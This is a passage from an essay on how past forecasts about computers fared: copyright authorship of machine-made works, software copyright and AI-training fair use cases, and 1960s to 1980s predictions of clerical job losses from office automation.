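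Judged by what people knew in 1978, CONTU was right about the computers that existed, as McCarthy's letter confirms. It erred by generalizing from them to all computers, with no time limit. The forecast still held up well for a long time. Programs that composed music remained a specialist interest for decades, and image generators reached the general public only in 2022. OTA saw the flaw within eight years because it asked what a program would have to do for the comparison with a camera to fail.

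### How the legal forecast fared in the United States

The Copyright Office still requires a human author and has applied that rule to generative AI. In February 2023 it refused to register the images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, because the artist had made them with an image generator. It then asked for public comments on AI and received more than 10,000 from 67 countries, according to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The commenters included authors, technology companies and a class of middle school students.

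The US Copyright Office published its conclusions on 29 January 2025. Copyright protects the output of generative AI only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the office's summary, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). A person can meet this standard if their own work is visible in the output, or if they creatively arrange or alter the output. Writing prompts is not enough by itself, as Privacy World explains in *Copyright Office Copyrighting AI-Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control* (2025). The office has registered hundreds of works that contain some AI-generated material.

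The Copyright Office in effect kept CONTU's requirement of human creative effort and dropped its "obvious" answer that whoever employs the computer is the author. In the office's view, a person who types a prompt and accepts the first picture is at most the author of the prompt, even though that person employed the computer.

The office still reached the same conclusion as CONTU, recommending that Congress leave the law as it is. This recommendation implies another forecast, which will be right only if examiners and judges can keep distinguishing people who control what a machine produces from people who merely ask for it. The office had an advantage over CONTU because it could examine machines that already existed.

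The courts have so far dealt with the simplest case. In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

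The judges relied mainly on the wording of the 1976 Copyright Act. Copyright belongs first to the author, so the author must normally be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The act also refers to an author's signature, nationality and intentions, none of which a machine has. The judges did not treat any one of these provisions as essential, since married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. But together, the provisions made sense only if authors were human.

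The judges also quoted CONTU's "inert instrument" passage at length as evidence of what people understood "author" to mean when Congress passed the act. CONTU's report came out two years after the act, but the judges answered that it reflected the thinking of 1976, and that Congress had left the rules on authorship alone when it amended the act in 1980. CONTU's factual forecast had failed by 2025, but the passage still helped to decide the case because it recorded what people had believed.

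So CONTU's legal forecast came true, though its reason for the forecast had stopped being true. It expected human authorship to remain the rule because computers would remain tools. The rule survived instead because of the statute's language, the Copyright Office's long practice and the judges' view that only Congress should change it. The judges put off the next question much as CONTU had. They wrote that if people one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives, Congress and the Copyright Office can address the question then.

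Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, he argued that Congress required originality and that the Copyright Office invented the human authorship requirement. He added that the office's test, applied consistently, would end protection for many photographs, since artists often benefit from results they did not foresee. The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). This leaves the appeals court's judgment in place but does not endorse it. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case.

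The appeals court in *Thaler* did not decide whether the user of an AI system can be the author of its output, because Thaler raised that argument too late, but the judges did remark that the author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". A Colorado case now raises the question directly. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair, and the Copyright Office refused to register it. In August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour and compared his use of Midjourney to the use of a camera, according to the case summary in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In January 2026 the office argued in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen was claiming expression that Midjourney had created.

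CONTU had used the camera to show that computers raised no new problem of authorship. Allen now makes the same comparison against the Copyright Office, which has to apply the rule. It helps him more than it would help Thaler, because Allen claims that he, not the machine, is the author. Its weakness is that a photographer usually chooses the scene, the angle and the moment, while someone using an image generator describes a picture and waits to see it. How much a person can control the image by writing and revising prompts is a question of degree, which CONTU's general statement about computers cannot settle.

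No ruling in Allen's case had appeared by early December 2026. For now, a machine cannot be an author under American law, and the Copyright Office will not register a picture based on prompts alone. Someone who edits or arranges AI output creatively can copyright that contribution. The courts have yet to decide how much control over the output a user needs to count as its author.

### Britain's rule and its neighbours

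Britain has had a rule for works without a human author since 1988, so it offers a rough test of CONTU's advice to do nothing. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the UK government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the rule or that it has a significant economic effect. The courts have hardly tested the rule.

The rule covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works only if they are original. Since 1988 the courts, following European Union law, have come to define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, one that shows a personal touch. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that definition. The government thought a court was unlikely to declare the rule meaningless, because Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect, but could not say how a judge would apply it. Parliament correctly foresaw that machines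 would produce such works, but its rule ran into difficulty because the legal definition of originality changed.

The government's consultation drew 11,520 responses, though fewer than half dealt with computer-generated works. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the question on the rule opposed keeping it. Many of them worked in the creative industries and feared a flood of machine-made competition, so the figure is a poor measure of general opinion. But AI companies did little to defend the rule. The main worry about abolishing it was that this would cause confusion, and some respondents suggested a much shorter term of protection instead, generally two to ten years.

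The British government proposes to abolish the rule unless evidence of its value appears, and to monitor its use in the meantime. Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress*, a guide for artists, describes the removal as deferred, and the legal news service Mondaq notes that the government has made no firm commitment, so the rule is still part of British law in December 2026. RPC reads it as usually making the person who wrote the prompt the author of an AI-generated picture, whereas the American office rejects that person's claim to authorship.

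India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules. India's copyright office applied its rule in 2026, when Thaler sought protection there for a work by DABUS, another of his systems. The office ruled that an AI-generated work can have copyright but an AI system cannot be its author, and it rejected the application when Thaler refused to change the author named on it (Thyagarajan, 2026, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*). Chinese courts have gone further without any special rule. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, a court protected an AI-generated image because the plaintiff had determined some of its details through his prompts. In the European Union, a work made entirely by a machine probably gets no copyright.

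These countries disagree about who can own the output, but their copyright offices and courts have not accepted a machine as the author. CONTU's legal forecast has therefore held, even where its answer about the user is still disputed.

The British experience suggests that CONTU's advice not to legislate did the United States little harm. The UK government observes that America and China attract more AI investment than Britain, and neither has a special rule for computer-generated works. The comparison is weak, because the conflict over originality may have discouraged people from relying on Britain's rule. Machine-made pictures and stories have also been common for only about four of the rule's 38 years, so for most of that time it had little to protect.

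## The copyright commission on software and on works copied into computers

CONTU recommended no new law for computer-made works, but it wanted Congress to amend the Copyright Act for computer programs and to delete section 117, which had frozen the law on computer uses of copyrighted works as it stood at the end of 1977. This advice rested on forecasts about how people would copy programs and other works and how software companies would compete.

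### The case for copyright in programs

CONTU based its reasoning on the cost of copying software. The first computers carried their instructions in their wiring, so copying the instructions cost about as much as building the machine. By the 1970s, a program on magnetic tape was expensive to write but cost very little to copy. CONTU concluded that few people would write programs for sale unless the law stopped others from copying them.

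CONTU allowed for two exceptions: a government or foundation might pay for a program, or the author might give it away. It thought both were rare outside universities and government research. Giving programs away is no longer rare. Linux, an operating system that programmers have given away since the early 1990s, runs most of the world's web servers. Its licence still depends on copyright, which lets its programmers require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes.

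The majority expected that copyright would not harm competition. CONTU counted several hundred independent software firms, one of which had reportedly started with less than $1,000 and was selling more than $100 million a year. A typical company spent between one and four cents of every $100 of income on packaged programs, so CONTU thought any effect on consumer prices would be too small to detect. It considered it "all but certain" that, if trends continued, independent firms would take a growing share of the software market from computer makers.

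Copyright would cover a program's wording but not the process it carries out. CONTU compared this to a game, which anyone may play but whose written rules nobody may reprint without permission. An owner also couldn't stop others from using wording that was the only way to do a job. CONTU expected such cases to be unusual, because a witness from a computing association had testified that programmers could in practice write the same program in dozens or hundreds of ways.

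CONTU conceded that new uses of programs might blur the line between a program's wording and the process it carries out, but thought it futile to draw that line in 1978. It expected most infringement, "at least in the immediate future", to be plain copying, and it left the harder cases to federal judges.

### Hersey's dissent

In the *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, John Hersey, a novelist who was president of the Authors League of America, accepted that copyright covered a programmer's written plans and drafts. But he regarded the finished program as a machine part, like a cam, the shaped piece of metal that makes a drill advance, pause and retract. A cam embodies a series of instructions, yet nobody calls it a literary work. Copyright had always protected communication with people, and Hersey thought that extending it to "communication" with machines would blur a distinction the law ought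 to keep.

He also expected software companies to keep relying on trade secrecy while also using copyright, so the public would see no more of their programs than before. His evidence was that the Copyright Office had registered only 1,205 programs between 1964 and the start of 1977, 971 of them from IBM and Burroughs, while programmers were writing about a million a year. He expected copyright to strengthen the large computer makers at the expense of small firms. And he warned that it could covertly protect the ideas in a program, since after enough rewriting only the ideas of the original remain.

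Melvin Nimmer, the commission's vice-chairman, voted with the majority but shared some of these doubts. In the *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Nimmer*, he worried that the majority's reasoning would justify protecting the written form of any original idea, which would turn copyright into "a general misappropriation law". Hersey had drafted a separate statute for software that would have protected both the expression and the innovative ideas in a program, according to Keplinger's *Computer Intellectual Property Claims* (1977). John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist, wrote in his letter of February 1978 that he was not especially impressed by Hersey's argument about machines, but he thought a special act along Hersey's lines would work better than copyright.

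Congress followed the majority. Arthur Levine, CONTU's former executive director, told a House subcommittee that the bill before it, H.R. 6934, carried out the commission's recommendations on programs (*Testimony of Arthur J. Levine*). The amendments became law in December 1980 with one important change. CONTU had wanted any "rightful possessor" of a program to be free to copy it into a computer, but the act gave this right to the "owner" of a copy. Many customers don't qualify, because software companies usually license their programs instead of selling them. After the amendments passed, the argument moved to the courts, as Kelso and Rebay observe in *Problems of Interpretation Under the 1980 Computer Amendment*.

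### What the courts and the market did

Plain copying was common, as CONTU had forecast. People copied disks for their friends, and the computer maker Franklin copied Apple's operating system. An appeals court ruled against Franklin in 1983. Harder cases soon followed. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), an appeals court treated a program's overall structure as protected expression, which was close to the covert protection of ideas that Hersey had feared.

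Later judges narrowed copyright protection for software. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992, reprinted by OpenCasebook), an appeals court said that before looking for infringement, judges should set aside the parts of a program dictated by efficiency or outside requirements. Altai had to pay for a version that contained copied code, but not for the version it had rewritten. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), another appeals court held that the menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet were a method of operation, which copyright does not cover. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming system was fair use, which the law allows without permission. The Court did not decide whether copyright covered those lines at all. In judging fair use, courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work,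 how much was copied and the effect on the work's market.

In all three cases, the company that reused the way another program worked won on the disputed point, which supports the majority's forecast that copyright would leave processes free. But the law took a long time to reach that result, and Oracle's lawsuit alone lasted more than ten years. Hersey had predicted that uncertainty would be expensive. His solution, to deny copyright to programs in the form that runs on a computer, would have made the law clearer but left software companies without copyright protection against plain copying.

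Neither side correctly foresaw how competition would develop. Independent software firms gained ground, as CONTU expected, and the limits on copyright also helped new computer makers. Compaq, for example, built machines compatible with IBM's Personal Computer by writing its own version of IBM's built-in control program. But one of the independent software firms, Microsoft, came to dominate operating systems, and in 2001 a federal appeals court held that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The court mostly rejected Microsoft's argument that its copyrights entitled it to stop computer makers from altering Windows.

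CONTU took the low cost of starting a software company as evidence that no company could dominate the market. It missed that users prefer the operating system with the most programs, while programmers write for the one with the most users. Hersey was right to worry about concentration, but he expected the established computer makers to benefit. CONTU's suggested remedy for a dominant firm, antitrust law, worked better than its forecast.

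Hersey's forecast about secrecy also came true. Companies generally sell programs in machine-readable form and keep the human-readable version to themselves, although they would probably have done this without copyright. Lawyers still disagree about whether Congress chose well. Patry (2003), in *Copyright and Computer Programs*, called the policy "a failed experiment", and Timothy Armstrong's *Symbols, Systems, and Software as Intellectual Property* (2018) asks in its subtitle whether it is time for a second CONTU. Yet most of the world has adopted the same approach. World Trade Organization rules, in force since 1995, require members to protect programs as literary works.

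### Loading a work into a computer

The rest of CONTU's forecasts concerned databases and other works stored in computers. Copyright owners and users had disagreed for years about whether an owner's rights should apply when a person puts a work into a computer or only when something comes out. CONTU decided that they apply when the work goes in, because storing a work in a computer's memory reproduces it, and the right to reproduce a work belongs to its owner. CONTU applied this rule even to someone who stored only one copy and charged nobody to use it, just as a public library would infringe by copying whole books to lend them out.

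CONTU thought copyright protects a database's arrangement but not its individual facts. Looking up one address or chemical formula would not infringe the copyright, but extracting and redistributing a substantial part of the database probably would.

CONTU expected fair use to excuse unauthorised loading of a work into a computer only "in limited instances". Its two examples were making a concordance (an index of every word in a work) and analysing a work's syntax, both of which would take a person a prohibitive amount of time without a computer. The researcher had to destroy the copy when the project ended unless the owner gave permission to keep it. CONTU also thought fair use should have "very limited force" where someone copied a database mainly for commercial use.

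McCarthy saw a gap in this reasoning before the commission finished its work. In the letter that survives in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory archive, he wrote that programs rather than people might become the main users of some databases. He said that what these programs would extract, and what would happen to it afterwards, "is hard to predict", so he advised relying on general principles, such as letting people control their property. He warned that a definition of fair use that ignored use by programs could produce "unexpected anomalies".

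McCarthy had written this to Keplinger, the CONTU attorney who described the commission's plans in 1977. Keplinger had already quoted the passage about concordances from a subcommittee report of July 1976. The passage appeared almost word for word in the final report, five months after McCarthy's letter.

### Training AI models

Programs did come to use copyrighted works on a large scale. To train a language model, a company collects an enormous amount of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. No person reads most of the text. Collecting it means copying it, which the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on training treats as reproduction, as CONTU did. The main argument in court is therefore about fair use. According to EconoTimes's *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the office concluded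 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that the company had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a central library. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The payment was for the pirated copies, so it is weak evidence of the price of lawful training.

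In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had dismissed this concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more competition for authors. The judges mainly disagreed about whether competition from a model's output counts as harm to the market for the books it was trained on.

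The first appeals court decision came in a case that did not involve generative AI. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, to train a competing legal search engine. A trial judge, who had earlier declined to decide fair use himself, ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. By then the technology was a "decidedly niche application", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025), and Ross was bankrupt. It had closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

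The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Mills thinks the decision rules out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, because the judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

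The decision also tested the merger doctrine, a limit CONTU had relied on for software. Under this doctrine, no one can own the only practical way to express an idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule leaves little choice of wording, and in the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance says the court got merger wrong.

In the largest case, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works, and in early November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Justice Department has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, Law360 reports in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Several of the briefs that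 OpenAI cites dispute the theory that large numbers of machine-made works count as harm. American courts have not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted works, as Williams (2026) notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

CONTU's guidance on fair use would not settle the question of AI training either, because both sides could cite it. A developer can argue that training is a very large syntactical analysis, which no group of people could do by hand. A publisher can answer that CONTU wanted researchers to destroy their copies and gave commercial copying little protection. McCarthy had warned of this kind of anomaly, though he did not foresee AI training. His preferred principle, letting people control their property, would favour the publishers, but both San Francisco judges ruled for the developers on training.

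CONTU's basic rule has lasted because a computer still has to copy a work to process it. Judges have applied the rule to AI without a new statute, and Law360's headline on Ross's dispute reads *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. CONTU's examples of fair use became outdated much faster because they depended on how researchers used computers in the 1970s. CONTU imagined a scholar who loaded one book, printed a concordance and erased the copy, but it did not consider a company that would load millions of books, keep them, and build a product that could generate new text.

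## Job-loss forecasts built on what machines could do

Forecasts about jobs concerned almost everyone who worked in an office. In the most alarming ones, the forecaster listed the tasks a machine could do, estimated the hours it would save, and subtracted those hours from the total hours worked. This method turns what a machine can do into a number of lost jobs, but it leaves out how customers respond when the work becomes cheaper.

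### The automation commission of 1966

American unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed automation, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to investigate. Its members included Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, and the economist Robert Solow. Some people believed that machines would soon produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. The commission wrote in its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, "We dissent from this view."

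The commissioners based this on productivity figures. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, which was faster but not a sharp break. Unemployment rises when output grows more slowly than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter working hours. The commissioners calculated that unemployment would not have risen between 1953 and 1960 if output had grown 0.4 percentage points faster each year. They therefore blamed weak demand for the rise and recommended that the government manage demand through taxes and spending. Unemployment was down to 3.8% by February 1966, after a large tax cut and with military spending on Vietnam rising.

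The commissioners also printed a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that clerical jobs would grow from 10.7 million in 1964 to 14.6 million in 1975. The actual number in 1975 was about 15 million, even though unemployment was 8.5% rather than the 3% the Bureau had assumed.

The economist Wassily Leontief disagreed with the report in his review for The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a similar commission in 1907 studying the employment of horses. Horse numbers had been rising for as long as anyone had counted them, and the average horse was eating better and working shorter hours. The commission would have projected that these trends would continue, just before cars and tractors replaced most working horses. Higher demand for farm products could not have kept horses employed, because tractors did the work more cheaply. Leontief thought machines could in principle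 replace human workers in the same way, although a democracy would not let people starve. He concluded that the important question was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

The commissioners were right about the next ten years, the only period Congress had asked them to consider. Leontief's objection concerned a longer period, and he gave no date. Eighteen years later he helped produce one of the best-known forecasts of what computers would do to office work.

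### Nora and Minc's 30%

In 1978, Nora and Minc estimated that new computer systems could eliminate up to 30% of jobs in French banks and insurance companies over ten years. In a passage that Weygand quotes, they argued that computerization lay at the heart of France's economic crisis but "may aggravate or help to resolve it". They hoped that more productive French companies would sell more abroad and so create jobs elsewhere in the economy.

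French banks kept adding staff slowly until the mid-1980s, when a gradual decline began. Neither the banks nor the insurers had lost close to 30% of their workers by 1988. The 30% makes more sense as an estimate of how much labour computers could save on a given amount of work. But the work grew as more people opened accounts and wrote cheques, and banks used much of the saved labour to handle the extra business. Readers who remembered the 30% as a forecast of job losses overlooked this growth.

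### Leontief and Duchin's model of the economy

The American forecasts of the mid-1980s were far more detailed, and more was at stake. In 1980 about one American worker in five did clerical work, in jobs such as secretary, bookkeeper, postal clerk and bank teller. Nearly 80% of these workers were women. More than 35% of employed women did clerical work, compared with 7.6% of employed men, according to the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987). People were also nervous because clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, just as personal computers were arriving in offices. Hunt and Hunt identify this as the only real fall in clerical employment in 25 years.

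In 1984, Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University published *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000*. Their input-output model used one table of what each industry buys from every other industry to make a unit of its product, and another of how many workers in each occupation the industry needs per unit. If customers buy an extra $1 million of insurance, the model counts the additional clerks needed at the insurer, at the printers and telephone companies that supply it, at their suppliers, and so on.

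To forecast the future, Leontief and Duchin changed the numbers in the tables to reflect computers, robots and office machines. They took the growth of consumer and government demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and ran four scenarios:

- In the first, no technology changed after 1980.
- In the second, industries adopted computers at a moderate pace.
- In the third, industries adopted computers faster.
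- The fourth used the technology of the third but reduced total demand until the number of jobs matched the number of available workers.

Leontief and Duchin needed the fourth scenario because the others called for more workers than the country would have, so their study did not forecast mass unemployment. In the fast scenario, the economy of 2000 needed about 20 million fewer workers, or roughly 12% fewer, than it would have with 1980 technology. The more striking result was the change in the mix of occupations. Leontief and Duchin expected clerical workers to fall from 17.8% of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000.

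Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, worked out what the fourth scenario implied for particular jobs between 1982 and 1995. In that scenario, clerical employment falls from 18.0 million to 17.8 million, while total employment grows by 34%. The number of bank tellers falls by 18% and the number of office machine operators by 72%. The number of cashiers grows by 39%, because Leontief and Duchin expected computers to affect them much less.

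Much of the result depended on assumptions about word processors. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would cut the time a typist needed by 80%, and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Together, these assumptions cut the typing hours needed for a given amount of work by 56%. Typing took up about 39% of secretaries' time, since 24% of them typed full-time and the rest typed for about a fifth of the day. The assumptions therefore cut the need for secretaries by about 22%.

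The 80% figure rested on thin evidence, an unsigned 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*. Other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited found savings of up to 50%, and one research organisation had saved only 20%. A 20% saving reduces the need for typists by 14% and for secretaries by 5% to 6%. Forecasters run their chosen number through input-output tables for the whole economy, so the final figures look equally precise whichever number they choose.

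The model also projected that the number of farmers and farm workers would rise by 46% between 1982 and 1995, an odd result because farm employment had been shrinking for decades. Leontief and Duchin wanted to isolate the effect of computers, so they assumed that no other technology would improve. In the model, computers did little for farm work while people bought more food, so farms needed more workers. This did little harm to a study of computers alone, but it made the model a poor guide to the future workforce.

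### Roessner's forecast, task by task

David Roessner and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology looked more closely at just two industries, banking and insurance. The Labor Department paid for the study, which also appeared in 1984. Roessner thought ten-year forecasts gave governments too little time to act, so he looked ahead to 2000.

His team of ten first forecast the technology. They then used the Delphi method, sending their draft to eight experts in each industry and revising it over two rounds of comments. They expected a breakthrough in machines that read print and recognise speech, which would be in widespread use by 1992 and eliminate most typing of data. The next breakthrough would be in artificial intelligence, and by 1998 software would be written automatically.

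Next, the team divided clerical work into six functions: input, processing, output, storing data, communication and monitoring. It treated each of twelve groups of jobs, from tellers to mail handlers, as a mixture of these functions. This approach had the advantage of not depending on the machines of 1984, since a clerk's "input" could mean typing in 1984 and speaking to a computer later. The team then estimated how much time technology would save each group in each period. Finally, it extended past growth in the industries' business in a straight line and calculated how many clerks the projected business would require.

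| Thousands of clerical workers | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: needed with 1980 productivity | 1,100 | 1,551 | 2,001 |
| Banking: time saved by technology | – | 18.7% | 58.8% |
| Banking: needed after the saving | 1,100 | 1,261 | 824 |
| Insurance: needed with 1980 productivity | 924 | 1,124 | 1,324 |
| Insurance: time saved by technology | – | 18.3% | 57.1% |
| Insurance: needed after the saving | 924 | 919 | 568 |

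So Roessner forecast that clerical employment in the two industries would grow for part of the 1980s, then fall to 31% below its 1980 level by 2000. It falls because the amount of business rises by the same quantity every year, while the labor savings accelerate from about 1.5% a year in the early 1980s to more than 4% in the late 1990s. Even the team's most cautious assumptions about technology led to fewer clerks by 2000.

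The estimates were suspiciously even. Each of the twelve groups was expected to need between 39% and 47% as much time in 2000 as in 1980, so the outlook was about equally bad for receptionists and data-entry clerks. Roessner suggested that companies would work hardest to automate whatever lagged behind. But Hunt and Hunt compared the estimates with changes in banks between 1970 and 1978, when telephone operators' share of jobs fell by 60% and typists' by 24%, while tellers' rose by 15% and computer operators' more than doubled. The forecast's six broad functions probably hid the differences that determined which jobs survived.

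### What cheaper office work does to demand

Hunt and Hunt, economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, wrote their review for the National Commission for Employment Policy. Their main objection was that both studies assumed automation would transform office work without affecting how much customers bought. Leontief and Duchin used the Bureau's forecast of demand, and Roessner projected it along a straight line. Demand grew in both studies, but by the same amount however cheap automation made the service, which is called the fixed-demand assumption.

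Suppose 100 clerks process insurance policies. Automation cuts the labour needed for each policy by 30%, and the price of a policy falls by 15%, because clerks' wages are only part of the cost. If people buy the same number of policies as before, the insurer needs 70 clerks.

If customers buy more when the price falls, the insurer needs more than 70 clerks. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, a price that falls to 0.85 of its old level raises sales to 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18 times the old level, so the insurer needs 70 × 1.18, or about 82 clerks. With an elasticity of 3, sales rise to 1 ÷ 0.85³, or about 1.63 times the old level, and the insurer needs about 114 clerks. Employment stays at 100 if the elasticity is about 2.2. The machine therefore eliminates 30 jobs if sales don't change, but adds about 14 if the elasticity is 3.

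We can run the same test on Roessner's figures. To keep its 1,100,000 clerks in 2000, banking would have needed about a third more business than in his straight-line projection. With an elasticity of 1, a 25% fall in the price of banking services would have been enough. Insurance would have needed about 63% more business, which would have required a 39% fall in price. His insurance forecast was therefore more robust than his banking forecast, although he presented them with equal confidence.

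Hunt and Hunt did not estimate an elasticity either. They argued that demand for services had grown faster than average and that there was "every reason to think" lower prices would increase it further. That is a reason to doubt the figure of 70, but it does not show whether the right one is 82 or 114. The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), expecting the effect on office jobs to depend largely on how growing demand for information interacted with rising productivity.

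Hunt and Hunt also questioned the projected savings, because office workers find new work to do when their existing work gets easier. Anyone with a word processor, they wrote, finds it irresistible to make one more revision, and spreadsheets encourage people to produce new tables and charts. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that a well-run office would soon stop this. Cheaper processing might also lead to new products that no one could list in advance, just as banks and insurers had introduced new services before.

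They also thought both studies treated the savings engineers had calculated as savings companies had achieved. Businesses had to pay for software, training, maintenance and breakdowns. International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated that over five years the direct labour savings from an office automation project usually covered no more than half its cost. Companies bought the machines mainly to improve their work, for example by answering customers faster. The machines were also less common than the headlines suggested. In a 1983 survey by the computer maker Honeywell, fewer than half of the secretaries in large, information-heavy workplaces had a word processor, personal computer or memory typewriter anywhere in their office area, and fewer than a quarter had one at their own desk.

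Productivity figures supported this scepticism. Since the late 1960s, investment per employee in finance and insurance had grown about five times as fast as in private business generally, yet output per hour in banking and insurance had lagged behind the average. Solow, who had sat on the 1966 commission, wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Part of the explanation may be that statisticians could not measure a bank's output very well, as Hunt and Hunt admitted.

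### Where the clerical jobs came from

To see how much automation had already mattered, they split the growth of clerical employment between 1972 and 1982 into three parts. They first calculated how many clerical jobs there would have been if clerical employment in every industry had grown by 21.1%, the same rate as total employment. They then adjusted for industries that grew faster or slower than average. The rest came from changes in the staffing ratio, the share of an industry's workers in a given occupation. If machines were replacing clerks faster than other workers, this ratio would fall.

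| Thousands of clerical jobs, 1972–82 | Jobs in 1972 | Change | From general growth | From industry growth | From staffing ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 14,326 | +4,120 | +3,029 | +625 | +466 |
| Finance | 2,007 | +743 | +424 | +457 | −138 |
| Services | 3,691 | +1,782 | +781 | +605 | +396 |
| Retail trade | 2,099 | +741 | +444 | +45 | +252 |
| Public administration | 1,678 | +149 | +355 | −53 | −153 |

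Clerical jobs grew by 4.12 million between 1972 and 1982, and about three-quarters of that growth came from a bigger economy. Rising staffing ratios added another 466,000, meaning that employers as a whole used more clerks per worker in 1982 than in 1972, after two decades of mainframe computers. In finance, probably the heaviest user of office machines, falling ratios eliminated 138,000 clerical jobs, but the industry grew so fast that it still employed 743,000 more clerks in 1982 than in 1972.

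This was good evidence against the idea that automation had already reduced clerical employment, but weaker evidence about the future. The method does not show why an industry grew, so it cannot show that cheaper, automated services created the 457,000 jobs that finance gained by outgrowing the economy. Rising incomes and new financial products could have produced the same growth. The final year, 1982, also fell in a deep recession, when companies laid off factory workers first, which raised the clerical share of the remaining workers.

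Changes in staffing ratios added 648,000 jobs in retail and services but cut a net 180,000 or so in the rest of the economy. The statistics of the time counted cashiers and teachers' aides as clerical workers, and they probably accounted for many of the gains in shops and schools. Clerks were already becoming less important in industries that employed people mainly to handle paper, such as finance and public administration.

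Hunt and Hunt saw the warning signs in finance but gave them little weight. They expected clerical employment to grow at an average or slightly below-average rate, and called an absolute decline in the foreseeable future "extremely unlikely". Shaping policy around the chance of one was "sheer folly", they wrote. They also mocked the idea of basing policy on artificial intelligence, which had been "kicking around research labs since the 1950s". They observed that people had predicted mass technological unemployment since the start of the industrial age and that it had never arrived. Leontief's horse commission could also have cited past experience to predict steady work for horses, and it would have been right until about 1910.

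### What happened to clerical work

Government statisticians moved cashiers out of the clerical group in the 1980 census and later reorganised the categories again. The figures below for 2000 and 2023 add cashiers back to the office workers, so they are approximate.

| Year | Clerical workers, with cashiers | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 14.3 million | 17% |
| 1982 | 18.4 million | 19% |
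| 2000 | about 22 million | 16% |
| 2023 | about 19 million | 12% |

The United States had about three million more clerical workers in 2000 than in 1982, whereas Leontief and Duchin had expected a slight fall by 1995. They were right that the clerical share of employment would shrink, but it was about 16% in 2000 rather than the 11.4% they had forecast. The decline from 1978 was less than a third as large as they expected.

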